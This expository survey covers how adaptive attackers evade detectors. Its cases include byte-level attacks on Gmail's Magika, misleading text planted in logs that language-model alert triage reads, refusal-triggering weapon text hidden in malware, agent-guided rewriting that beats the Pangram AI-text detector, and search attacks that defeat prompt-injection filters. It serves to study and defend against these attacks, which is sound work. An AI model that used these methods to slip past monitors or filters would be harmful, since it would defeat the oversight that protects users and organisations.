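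Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a similar mismatch in MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Adding random bytes, or bytes from harmless programs, evaded it at most 1% of the time. Adding 10 kilobytes of carefully chosen bytes, with white-box access, evaded it 16.8% of the time. But at a threshold of 0.5, MalConv flagged 29.9% of harmless programs built with Microsoft development tools that were missing from its training data, compared with 0.09% of those built with familiar tools. A detector that used structural features of the files handled the unfamiliar programs well, so the problem lay in what MalConv had learned from the bytes.

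Malware can evade a narrowly trained detector even if its author changes nothing. Security companies often train detectors on program behaviour recorded in sandboxes. Kaya (2023), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, found that such detectors performed poorly on behaviour recorded from real computers, and attributed this to distribution shift.

### A file-type model inside Gmail

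The best-documented attack on a system in everyday use targeted Magika, a Google model that identifies file types, rather than attacking a malware detector directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) explains Magika's role in Gmail. A fast check first compares each attachment with signatures of known malware. If it finds no match, Magika and some older tools identify the file type and send the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. Running every scanner on every attachment would take too much time and computing power.

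Magika improved this step considerably. According to *Magika* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, it sends several million files a day to Microsoft Office document scanners that would not otherwise have examined them. Its developers did not design it to withstand attacks, and they invited other researchers to try attacking it.

Google had published the Magika model, and Gmail was using the same weights, so Nasr and colleagues had white-box access. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 from each of the beginning, middle and end. The attack used the gradient to choose which of these bytes to change.

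The researchers first ignored whether the altered files would still open. They tested ten files of each of 113 types, and changing five bytes per file made Magika misidentify 90% of them. They then allowed changes only in parts of a file that don't affect what it does, such as comments, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript. Changing thirteen bytes was enough for a 90% success rate, and with no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

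Thirteen bytes is a tiny part of a multi-megabyte file but almost 1% of what Magika reads. The number measures how fragile the model was, but it is only a rough guide to the attacker's effort because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a malware author who can change thirteen bytes of a comment can usually change a thousand.

The 90% is also the rate at which Magika misidentified files, not the rate at which malware got through Gmail. Nasr and colleagues report one success against the whole system. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that it would pass the signature check. They altered it to mislead both Magika and older file-type tools, and removed the .pdf extension because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled. They state that Gmail would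 have caught the file without these changes, but they don't report sending an unaltered copy with its extension removed.

An attack that fools Magika can still fail at other steps. Suppose half of new malware passes the signature check, Magika misidentifies 90% of what remains, the wrong scanner misses 95% of the files it receives, and one recipient in ten opens a file that has no extension. The attack then succeeds about 4% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1). All of these numbers except the 90% are invented, but the missing extension does matter in practice. The altered PDF opened normally on Ubuntu Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

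Misrouting is still valuable to an attacker because it avoids the hardest step, fooling a scanner built for that type of malware. Even if Google made its PDF scanner much better, this attack would still work because the file never reaches that scanner.

### Protecting the Gmail model

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a way to protect Gmail's copy of the model while keeping a version public. In these tests, the attacker knew how Google had built and trained the model but not its exact weights, so they had to train substitute models and attack those instead.

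| What Google keeps secret | Result |
|---|---|
| The weights from a new training run | With one substitute and ten changed bytes, 35% success. More substitutes bring it close to the white-box rate. |
| Which parts of each file the model reads | Success rises above 90% if the attacker trains enough substitutes, up to 4,096 in the test. |
| A key that scrambles the bytes before the model reads them | With 512 substitutes and 50 changed bytes, 20% success. |

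They also tried adversarial training. The resulting models resisted changes up to the size used in training, but larger changes evaded them almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and below 90% when they changed fifteen.

Gmail adopted the secret-key defence. It encrypts a file's bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses ten or more, and the model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. Without the key, an attacker can't predict how changing the file will alter what the model receives. One round adds less than a microsecond per file. With more rounds, the model's accuracy drops sharply because the encryption hides the patterns it needs.

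The scrambling accounts for only part of the fall in attack success from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50, because the attacker in the first test had the model's weights and the attacker in the second did not. Withholding the weights had already cut success to 35% for an attacker with one substitute model, although only the scrambling held up against hundreds of them. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed by obtaining the weights and key, or by sending enough queries. Anyone with a Gmail account can send queries. Their stated aim was only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system.

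### Language models as analysts

Security teams now also use language models to examine suspicious code and sort alerts. Check Point Research describes systems in which a model analyzes a program using an analyst's tools, sometimes with permission to run commands. Because these models process text that the attacker wrote, the attacker has a new way to influence the verdict.

Canale tested language models that review security alerts in a simulated company network. Other software combined suspicious events into alerts, and a language model read each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some background on the people and devices involved. If the model judged an alert benign with at least 70% confidence, the system closed the alert and no human saw it. The test used Google's Gemini 4 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. Even when no one tried to mislead the models, Gemini 4 left 12 of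 the 39 detected attacks with no open alert, and flash-lite left 17. Both closed about 90% of the false alarms.

Commands addressed to the model and planted in the logs had almost no effect. They caused flash-lite to close one case and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then used another language model as an adaptive attacker. It wrote text for fields that an intruder controls, such as a program's name, received only the verdict, and tried again with new text.

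| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the test | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Left for the attacker to try | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one try | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four tries | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight tries | 56% | not tested |

If each try had the same independent chance of success as the first, the attacker would have succeeded in about 87% of cases within eight tries against flash-lite and 52% within four against Gemini 4. The actual rates were far lower, so some attacks were evidently much easier to explain away than others.

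The text that worked gave the activity an innocent explanation. Canale had instructed the models to treat everything in the logs as data and never as an instruction, but this doesn't protect against a false explanation, because a model can follow the rule and still rely on false data.

The test gave the attacker an important advantage, because a real intruder may never learn whether an alert was closed and leaves more traces with every try. The model called the case malicious in over 80% of the attempts, so an intruder who had to experiment on the live system would probably attract attention.

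Fixed limits on the model's authority also helped. Canale added a rule that the model could close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the other software had rated the risk below 0.9. This lowered the attacker's success rate to 30% against flash-lite, with up to eight tries, and to 8% against Gemini 4, with up to four. In a more complete system, where most serious alerts went to human analysts whatever the model decided, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. But even if the true success rate were 35%, seven attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. With so few cases and a simulated network, the study is better evidence of how these attacks work than of how often they would succeed in a real company.

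Real malware authors have also begun planting text to keep language models from analyzing their code. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* reported that at least one developer was adding text about nuclear and biological weapons to spyware. The text was in a comment at the start of the file. Computers skip comments when they run a program, but a language model that reads the file from the top might refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code.

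In August 2026, the security company ESET described a similar attempt by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, against a target in Ukraine. The group's script was meant to download and install more malware, and the group had added a comment containing a request for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

ESET's account describes what the attackers were apparently trying to do, but it is not evidence that they succeeded. The Help Net Security article *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety guardrails* covers the finding and quotes ESET's head of AI, but it mentions no case of a scanner stopping and no test of whether one would. He argued that companies should combine AI with other kinds of detection, which is sensible advice, but ESET sells products of that kind.

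A refusal helps the attacker if the scanner treats it as "nothing found", because the malware then gets through. If the scanner instead sends every unfinished file to another check, the planted text makes the malware more conspicuous. The technique does nothing against detectors that don't use a language model. According to the analysis quoted by Schneier on Security, fixed rules and checks on a program's behaviour still work on the June spyware, and the trick mainly threatens systems that show each file to a language model first.

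## How easily are detectors of AI-generated text and media evaded?

AI-written text is easier to disguise than a malicious program, because the text only has to keep its meaning while the program has to keep running. A language model can reword a whole essay in seconds without changing its meaning. Some students and spammers have good reason to disguise AI text, and companies sell them "humanizers", tools that rewrite it so that detectors classify it as human-written.

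### Where text detectors get their examples

To train a detector, developers usually take human texts from before 2022, when few people used language models, and have a model write a "mirror" of each one. They can't rely on AI-written essays collected from the internet, because nobody can confirm who wrote them. Ren and colleagues made mirrors of scientific abstracts by having a model summarise each abstract, write a new one from the summary, and check the grammar. The detector then learned to tell originals from mirrors.

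Matching the topics removes one shortcut, but the pairs are narrow in other ways. The AI half contains only text from models that existed when the developer made it, written in response to the developer's own prompts. The human half ends in 2022. Extending it is expensive because anything published since then may be partly AI-written, so the developer would have to pay people to write and make sure they don't use a language model. Paid writing also differs from most other human writing.

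Pangram trains its detector on unusually broad data, which Ren and colleagues describe as millions of texts from dozens of fields. Emi and Spero (2024), who work for the company, tested the detector on ten kinds of text and eight language models, and reported error rates over 38 times lower than those of leading commercial competitors. The detector is therefore a good test of whether broad training is enough to prevent evasion.

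### New models and newer human writing

Ren and colleagues trained small detectors, each on sentences from one language model, and tested them on sentences from that model and others. The detectors almost always caught more than 89% of the AI sentences from the model they were trained on. But a detector trained on Meta's Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the sentences from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Detectors transferred better between models whose sentences a simple classifier could not easily distinguish.

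Pangram had the same problem when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The researchers had the new model write mirrors of 100 abstracts from 2010, without trying to disguise them. Pangram labelled 34% of the mirrors as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Its accuracy on GPT-5.4 rose considerably after a new version of the detector came out in May.

Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's output at the time. With 100 abstracts, the margin of error on the 34% is about nine percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Ren and colleagues suggest that their prompt, the subject matter or the text length might explain it.

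Human writing also changes over time, but the effect on detectors is hard to measure because nobody has a large collection of recent text that is certainly human. The researchers therefore pretended that language models had become common after 2010. They trained detectors on human abstracts from 2010 and AI-generated mirrors of them, then tested the detectors on later abstracts that were still certainly human. Their own detector wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020.

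They also tested a method that many studies use to estimate, from counts of words and phrases, how much of a collection is AI-written. After training on 2010 text, it attributed 15.1% of the sentences in 2020 abstracts to language models, compared with 2.3% in 2010. The true share was close to zero in both years. Some of the rise may reflect new research topics rather than a new writing style, but either would mislead a study of how fast AI use is growing.

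Pangram seems to have handled this drift so far. Its estimate of the growth in AI use between 2023 and 2025 was close to that of a detector Ren and colleagues adapted to current text, while their ordinary detectors estimated a rise more than three times as large. But there is no ground truth for those years. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged no published abstracts from 2013–2015 and 14.9% of those from 2023–2025. Many of the recent authors may have used AI, so the number of false positives is unknown.

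### Paraphrasers, fixed benchmarks and tuned models

The first widely noticed attacks on text detectors needed no access to the detector. Krishna and colleagues built a language model that rewords paragraphs, described in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (2023). Rewording text with this model cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, which relies on a language model's word probabilities, from 70.3% to 4.6% at a false positive rate of 1%.

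Later trained classifiers were much harder to evade by paraphrasing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested several detectors on 30 GPT-4o articles with an extra round of paraphrasing and 30 without. At its strictest setting, Binoculars, another detector based on word probabilities, caught 96.7% of the unparaphrased articles but only 13.3% of the paraphrased ones. Pangram and GPTZero caught all the articles in both groups.

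RAID, a benchmark that Dugan and colleagues published in 2024, made such tests larger and more systematic. Its more than six million texts include the output of 11 language models and versions altered in fixed ways, such as by paraphrasing, using alternative spellings or replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. When Ren and colleagues trained a detector on the unaltered texts, its AUC was 0.97 on paraphrased text but 0.79 on text with lookalike letters. Commercial detectors now score close to the maximum on such benchmarks. But RAID is a static test set, so it doesn't test detectors against attackers who adapt to them.

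An attacker can also change the language model itself. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks and colleagues used a detector to pick the more human-looking text in each pair of a model's outputs, then trained the model to prefer it. The tuned model's text evades the detector without being rewritten. In *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots*, Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023) report that an attacker with access to the detector's human reference texts and outputs can also prevent the detector from learning, even if the developer labels all the attacker's texts correctly.

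Tuning a large model takes a lot of compute, so *Humanizing the Machine* (2024) describes tuning a small one and using it to steer a larger one toward text that evades detectors. The effect depended heavily on the detector. In one test on text from Llama 3 70B, the AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.753 for a detector that used only average word probability, but only from 1.000 to 0.980 for Fast-DetectGPT. On text from Mixtral, Fast-DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.830 to 0.326, far worse than chance.

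Both approaches appeared in the 2026 edition of ELOQUENT, a competition in which some teams build detectors and others submit AI text meant to evade them. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes an entry that used a version of Llama 3.2 the team had tuned to evade detection. Another team, UTS, took the top five places. According to *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026), the team changed the structure of its texts so that they differed from what detectors had learned to recognise. The ranking only compares teams with each other, so a team can win even if detectors catch most of its texts.

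### An automated attack on Pangram

Ren and colleagues tested how well an adaptive attacker with black-box access could evade Pangram. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write instructions for disguising AI text. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, applied the instructions to 15 abstracts, and the agent submitted the results to Pangram. The agent then looked for patterns in the abstracts that had passed, wrote new instructions, and tried again. It stopped once Pangram rated the rewritten abstracts, on average, as more likely human than AI. The researchers confirmed the result on 50 other abstracts before rewriting the full set.

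The agent needed about ten sets of instructions with 15 abstracts each, or roughly 150 verdicts. Lowd and Meek's attacker used tens of thousands to find the best words for evading a spam filter. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96.0% on ordinary mirrors to 27.0% on the rewritten ones, counting each "AI-assisted" verdict as half a detection. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on human text and on AI text, fell from 98% to 63.5%. These figures imply that Pangram made no errors on the human abstracts in either test, so the entire drop came from AI text it missed.

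A rewrite could also evade detection by leaving out most of the content or inventing new material. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare 100 abstracts with their rewrites. The rewrites generally preserved the content, and those that changed it more were no more likely to pass as human. An AI's judgment is weaker evidence than that of a panel of scientists. The attack also covered only scientific abstracts, and instructions developed for them might work less well on fiction or news.

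The researchers couldn't retrain Pangram, so they continued the experiment with their own detector, which they retrained on all the earlier rewrites before each new attack. The agent needed 15 sets of instructions to succeed in the second round and 35 in the third. In the last round, the detector caught 49.2% of AI sentences.

### Why other tests find Pangram nearly perfect

Several independent evaluations had been much more favourable. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. They then had four language models write matching passages from short prompts that gave a topic and length. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3–2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them.

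Their headline figures are slightly better but less realistic, because they chose the best threshold for each genre using the same passages they tested on. Pangram's best threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0000 for novels. No user could have known these thresholds in advance, so the results at a threshold of 0.5 are the better guide.

Jabarian and Imas also ran every AI passage through a humanizer called StealthGPT at its default setting. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages for any combination of genre and model, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. In the study by Russell and colleagues, Pangram caught 98% of 150 AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of 150 human ones. It did worst on articles that OpenAI's o1-pro had written to look human, catching 90%.

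In tests by Epoch AI, the detector Pangram caught all 297 passages that three current models wrote from basic prompts. When Epoch AI gave the same models five passages by a particular author and had them imitate the style, Pangram missed 10% of the results. It missed 1% of the imitations in fiction and 25% in scientific writing. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it missed 48% of the scientific imitations, though that figure comes from only 33 passages. None of the prompts used feedback from Pangram.

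| AI text | Study | Missed by Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday genres, plain prompts | Jabarian and Imas | 1.3–2.7% |
| The same passages after StealthGPT | Jabarian and Imas | 0–5% |
| Articles by o1-pro, written to look human | Russell and colleagues | 10% |
| Blogs, fiction and science, basic prompts | Epoch AI | 0% |
| The same genres, imitating an author | Epoch AI | 10% |
| Abstracts, ordinary mirrors | Ren and colleagues | 4% |
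| Abstracts from the newly released GPT-5.4 | Ren and colleagues | 66% |
| Abstracts, rewritten using Pangram's verdicts | Ren and colleagues | 73% |
| AI versions of abstracts from 2013–2015 | *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | 19.4% |
| The same abstracts after a humanizer | *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | 98.5% |

The studies used different versions of Pangram, so small differences between their results mean little. The large differences aren't contradictions, because the studies measured different things. Plain prompts produce text much like the mirrors Pangram trains on, and the company can buy access to a popular humanizer and train on its output. But it had no examples of GPT-5.4's writing before that model existed, or of the agent's instructions before the agent wrote them. Genre also matters, since the worst results in the table all come from scientific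 abstracts, which are short and formulaic. The last row shows that a ready-made humanizer can sometimes evade Pangram as well as an attack designed for it, so Pangram's good result against StealthGPT doesn't extend to every such tool.

The studies agree much more closely about false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, when there should have been almost no AI text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a newer version of Pangram had a false positive rate of 0.00% and caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero made any errors on 200 human texts from RAID. A detector tuned to avoid false accusations will tend to miss unfamiliar AI text, which is roughly what the evasion results show.

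The low false positive rates apply to text written entirely by humans. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of human abstracts that a language model had only polished. These count as errors only if the institution allows such editing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports much higher false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use. In the study of web content, Pangram caught 70.8% of AI text in languages other than English, even though nobody was trying to evade it.

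Russell and colleagues hired five people who often used language models for writing, and a majority vote of the five misjudged only one of 300 articles. Individually, some had the same weakness as a narrowly trained detector. One reader caught 96.7% of GPT-4o's articles with no false alarms, but in a second set caught only 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. This reader had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that AI models overuse.

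### The theoretical limit

Could AI text become impossible to detect? The answer depends on how much the distributions of human and AI text overlap. Let S be the set of texts that a detector calls human. H(S) is the share of human texts that fall in S, and M(S) is the share of machine texts that do. The detector's balanced accuracy is

½H(S) + ½(1 − M(S)) = ½ + ½(H(S) − M(S)).

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between H(S) and M(S) that any choice of S can produce. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. No detector can therefore have a balanced accuracy above

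(1 + TV)/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the best possible balanced accuracy is 60%. The true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, so a university that tolerates falsely accusing 1% of honest students could catch at most 21% of the AI essays, however good its detector.

*Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) argues that as language models get better at imitating people, the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI-generated text will shrink until even the best detector does little better than guessing. Paraphrasing can reduce this distance further. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) responds that detection remains possible unless the two distributions are identical, provided the detector sees enough text from the same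 source.

Both arguments are mathematically sound, and an example shows how they are compatible. Suppose human and AI essays differ only in one feature, which appears in 60% of AI essays and 40% of human essays. TV is then 0.2, and a detector given one essay is right 60% of the time. Now suppose the detector is given several essays from one author, who either wrote all of them or used AI for all of them. If it classifies them by whether most have the feature, it is right about 85% of the time with 25 essays and about 98% with 101.

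The amount of text required grows quickly as the difference shrinks. If the shares were 51% and 49%, TV would be 0.02, and reaching 98% would take about 10,000 essays. In general, a TV ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many samples.

So the dispute is partly about how people use detectors. A social network may have thousands of posts from a suspicious account, but a teacher often has to judge a single essay. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. Sentences in one essay share a topic and a style, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated sentences. If an author uses AI for only some essays, the signal in the combined total is also weaker.

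For now, the limit doesn't explain why detectors fail. If a detector has a balanced accuracy of b, the total variation distance (TV) is at least 2b − 1, apart from sampling error. In the last round of their contest, Ren and colleagues adapted a detector using unlabelled samples of the disguised text, and it reached 94.4% on single sentences. This puts the TV between the human and disguised sentences at about 0.89 or more. The disguised text was clearly different from human writing, but the ordinary detectors had not learned the difference. Ren and colleagues leave open whether future models will close the gap, and people who read a lot of AI text may also start to write more like it.

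### Images and video

Some image generators are trained to fool a detector. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* that a generative adversarial network trains two networks together, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by learning what gets past the detector. Other detectors can still catch its images, because such generators can leave statistical traces that another detector can learn.

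Image attackers, unlike text attackers, can also change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Carlini and Farid tested this in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020) on a detector that had an AUC of 0.95 on pictures from most of the generators then available, although its developers had trained it on only one. With white-box access, they changed only the lowest bit of each pixel's value and cut the AUC to 0.0005, which means the detector rated almost every fake as more authentic than almost every real photograph. Without any access to the detector, they altered images to fool a substitute model, and those images still lowered the detector's AUC to 0.22.

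A defender who knew about the attack couldn't solve the problem by reversing the detector's verdicts, because other people's unaltered fakes would then be labelled real. A more serious obstacle for the attacker is that websites often compress and resize uploaded pictures, which can erase such small changes. But this can also remove traces that detectors rely on. Gazis and colleagues note that deepfake producers already blend, smooth and re-encode their output to make it look convincing, which often hides obvious traces even when they aren't trying to evade a particular detector.

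Recent benchmarks of image detectors mostly don't measure adaptive attacks, even when they use the word "adversarial". In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on what they call an adversarial set of 100 images. They picked the images by hand for their difficulty, including subtle face swaps and real photographs with small AI edits. Like Deepfake-Eval-2024, it is a static test on hard cases, since nobody altered the images in response to a detector's results.

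Commercial services typically did best on these images, followed by general-purpose AI models that can read images, and then open-source detectors. However, the best open-source detector had a higher AUC than any general-purpose model, meaning it ranked fakes above real images more reliably. Some detectors with a high AUC still made poor decisions at their default threshold. Accuracy was misleading because 79 of the 100 images were fake. The set also has too few real images to measure false positives well, since with only 21, a single false alarm changes a detector's false positive rate by almost five percentage points.

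## How well do filters for malicious prompts withstand adaptive attackers?

A jailbreak comes from the chatbot's user, whereas a prompt injection comes from an outsider who wants someone else's AI agent to do something harmful, such as forwarding private files.

Many companies screen for malicious prompts with a filter, a separate detector that reads the main model's input or output. The filter is typically a small text classifier fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. It is easy to add because developers don't have to change the main model.

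### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers of such defences often report that almost no attacks succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that these figures mean little, because the developers had tested their defences against fixed collections of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defence. They attacked 12 published defences again. The developers of most of these had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

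The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient methods calculate which words to change. Reinforcement learning trains one language model to write attacks on another. In a search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts. For the fourth kind, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they expected to work best. Two defences that only mark or repeat the trusted instructions had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks, but the search attack succeeded against each more than 95% of the time.

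Four of the 12 defences were filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The researchers tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, files and travel bookings while an attacker tries to make it do something else. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of the planted text, and another model rated the outcome of each from 1 to 10. Gemini then received the best attempts with the agent's responses and the filter's verdict and confidence score. Each scenario allowed up to 800 queries. The table gives the results when Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the agent under attack.

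| Filter | Success of the benchmark's standard attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The query counts leave out scenarios where the search failed, and the Protect AI row leaves out some attack goals that the filter accidentally made impossible.

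PIGuard is the clearest example of how a static test can mislead. It stopped the standard attack every time, but the search attack succeeded in 71% of scenarios. PIGuard was still the most resistant filter, though with it in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues consider it unclear whether PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were made lenient enough to bring false alarms down to a practical level. PromptGuard had little effect on the agent's ordinary tasks but barely reduced the success of even the standard attack.

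The choice of agent can also make a filter look effective. The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a filter, so a developer who ran only that test could give a perfect score to a filter that did nothing. The search attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time without a filter, and between 49% and 81% of the time with one.

These success rates assume a well-informed attacker. Anyone can run a published filter on their own computer and read its confidence scores, but Model Armor is proprietary, and an attacker who plants text in a stranger's inbox may never learn what the agent did with it. The filters also raised the median number of queries per attack from 13 to between 21 and 46, which is still very few.

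Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works. MELON, another of the 12, runs the agent twice, the second time asking it only to summarise what it has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to the text rather than the user. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know this design. When the attacker did, the attack found text that made the agent behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

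The people in the contest did better still. On 29 scenarios covering filters and other defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while in each scenario at least one participant succeeded. This comparison favours the humans, because many of them attacked each scenario independently and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

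Most submissions failed. Against agents protected by Protect AI's filter, between 0.0% and 32.5% succeeded, depending on the agent. As with other detectors, a low success rate per attempt gave little protection against many people who could keep trying.

### Why the filters failed

Nasr and colleagues blame defences' weakness against adaptive attackers on overfitting to small, static sets of attacks. Developers build known attacks into a defence, often by training on them, and rely on machine learning to generalise to new ones. But public collections are small and attackers can always write something unlike them, so the attacks that matter come from outside the training distribution. Nasr and colleagues add that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

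The experiments fit the explanation that narrow training data makes filters brittle, but they don't prove it, because none tested whether a filter retrained on broader data would hold up better. The tests that left whole datasets out of training give the explanation some support, since the filters missed attacks that weren't written to evade them.

Filters probably also fail because many of the successful injections read like routine office notes and contain no obvious attempt to override the user. A colleague could have written the same words honestly, so a filter that checks only the note's text can't block it without also blocking harmless ones. More training examples wouldn't remove that overlap. The filter would need information about what the user had asked for and whether the sender had any right to give instructions.

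Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters a useful layer of defence, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attackers.

### False alarms on real traffic

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well detection thresholds set on curated harmless prompts carry over to real users. They ran four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal numbers instead of the prompt's wording, plus a simpler detector based on perplexity, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

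Each threshold was set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied to harmless prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. On one collection of these prompts, ToxicChat, a detector called MTK had a false positive rate between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On another, WildChat, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

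The researchers set the thresholds with only 200 Dolly prompts, so some error was inevitable, but most of the false-alarm rates were too high to be due to chance. MTK produced fewer false alarms when they set its threshold with equally small samples of ToxicChat. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds set on one collection of real traffic worked better on the other than thresholds set on Dolly did.

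Setting the threshold on real traffic brought false positives back to about 5%, but the detectors then missed many more attacks. Much of MTK's apparent success had come from a threshold that flagged too many harmless prompts. With the new threshold, its average detection rate across twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2, and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3.

The averages also hid attack families that MTK almost never caught. One family, SAA, adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for these attacks but caught only 11.4% of them. Their scores were bunched just below the threshold, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught them all, while raising false positives from 5.4% to 7.6%. On Llama 3, the AUC was 0.918 and MTK caught 0.2% of the attacks.

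At a false positive rate of 1%, the best detector that uses a model's internal values caught 41.6% of attacks, averaged across attack families. MTK on Llama 3 had the highest average AUC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with a bank of 1,600 harmless and malicious examples. To test whether a gap in these examples caused the missed attacks, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 malicious examples with prompts that resembled SAA attacks and reset the threshold. Detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Changing the examples to catch one attack can therefore weaken detection of others, as adding obfuscated programs did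 for some malware detectors.

All of these attacks were published jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to the detectors. The study covers small chat models and research methods, some of which the researchers had to modify, so its exact rates may not apply to commercial filters. But a company that sets a threshold on tidy example prompts faces the same problem whichever detector it uses.

### Classifiers trained on broad synthetic data

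Anthropic has reported much better results with filters trained on far more varied examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as how to obtain restricted chemicals. They had a language model without safety training write requests and answers in every category. They then translated and paraphrased these texts, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added large collections of harmless text.

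They used this data to fine-tune language models as classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. Another reads the chatbot's answer as it appears and stops it if the score gets too high.

In the main test, 183 active participants tried to bypass a prototype and get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew the system's general design but could only send it messages. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Such a method would be most useful to someone without expertise, who would need reliable help with many steps.

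The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400. No submitted method drew answers to all ten questions, even when an answer with half the detail of an unprotected model's counted as success. When answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions, using several methods. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable in a real product.

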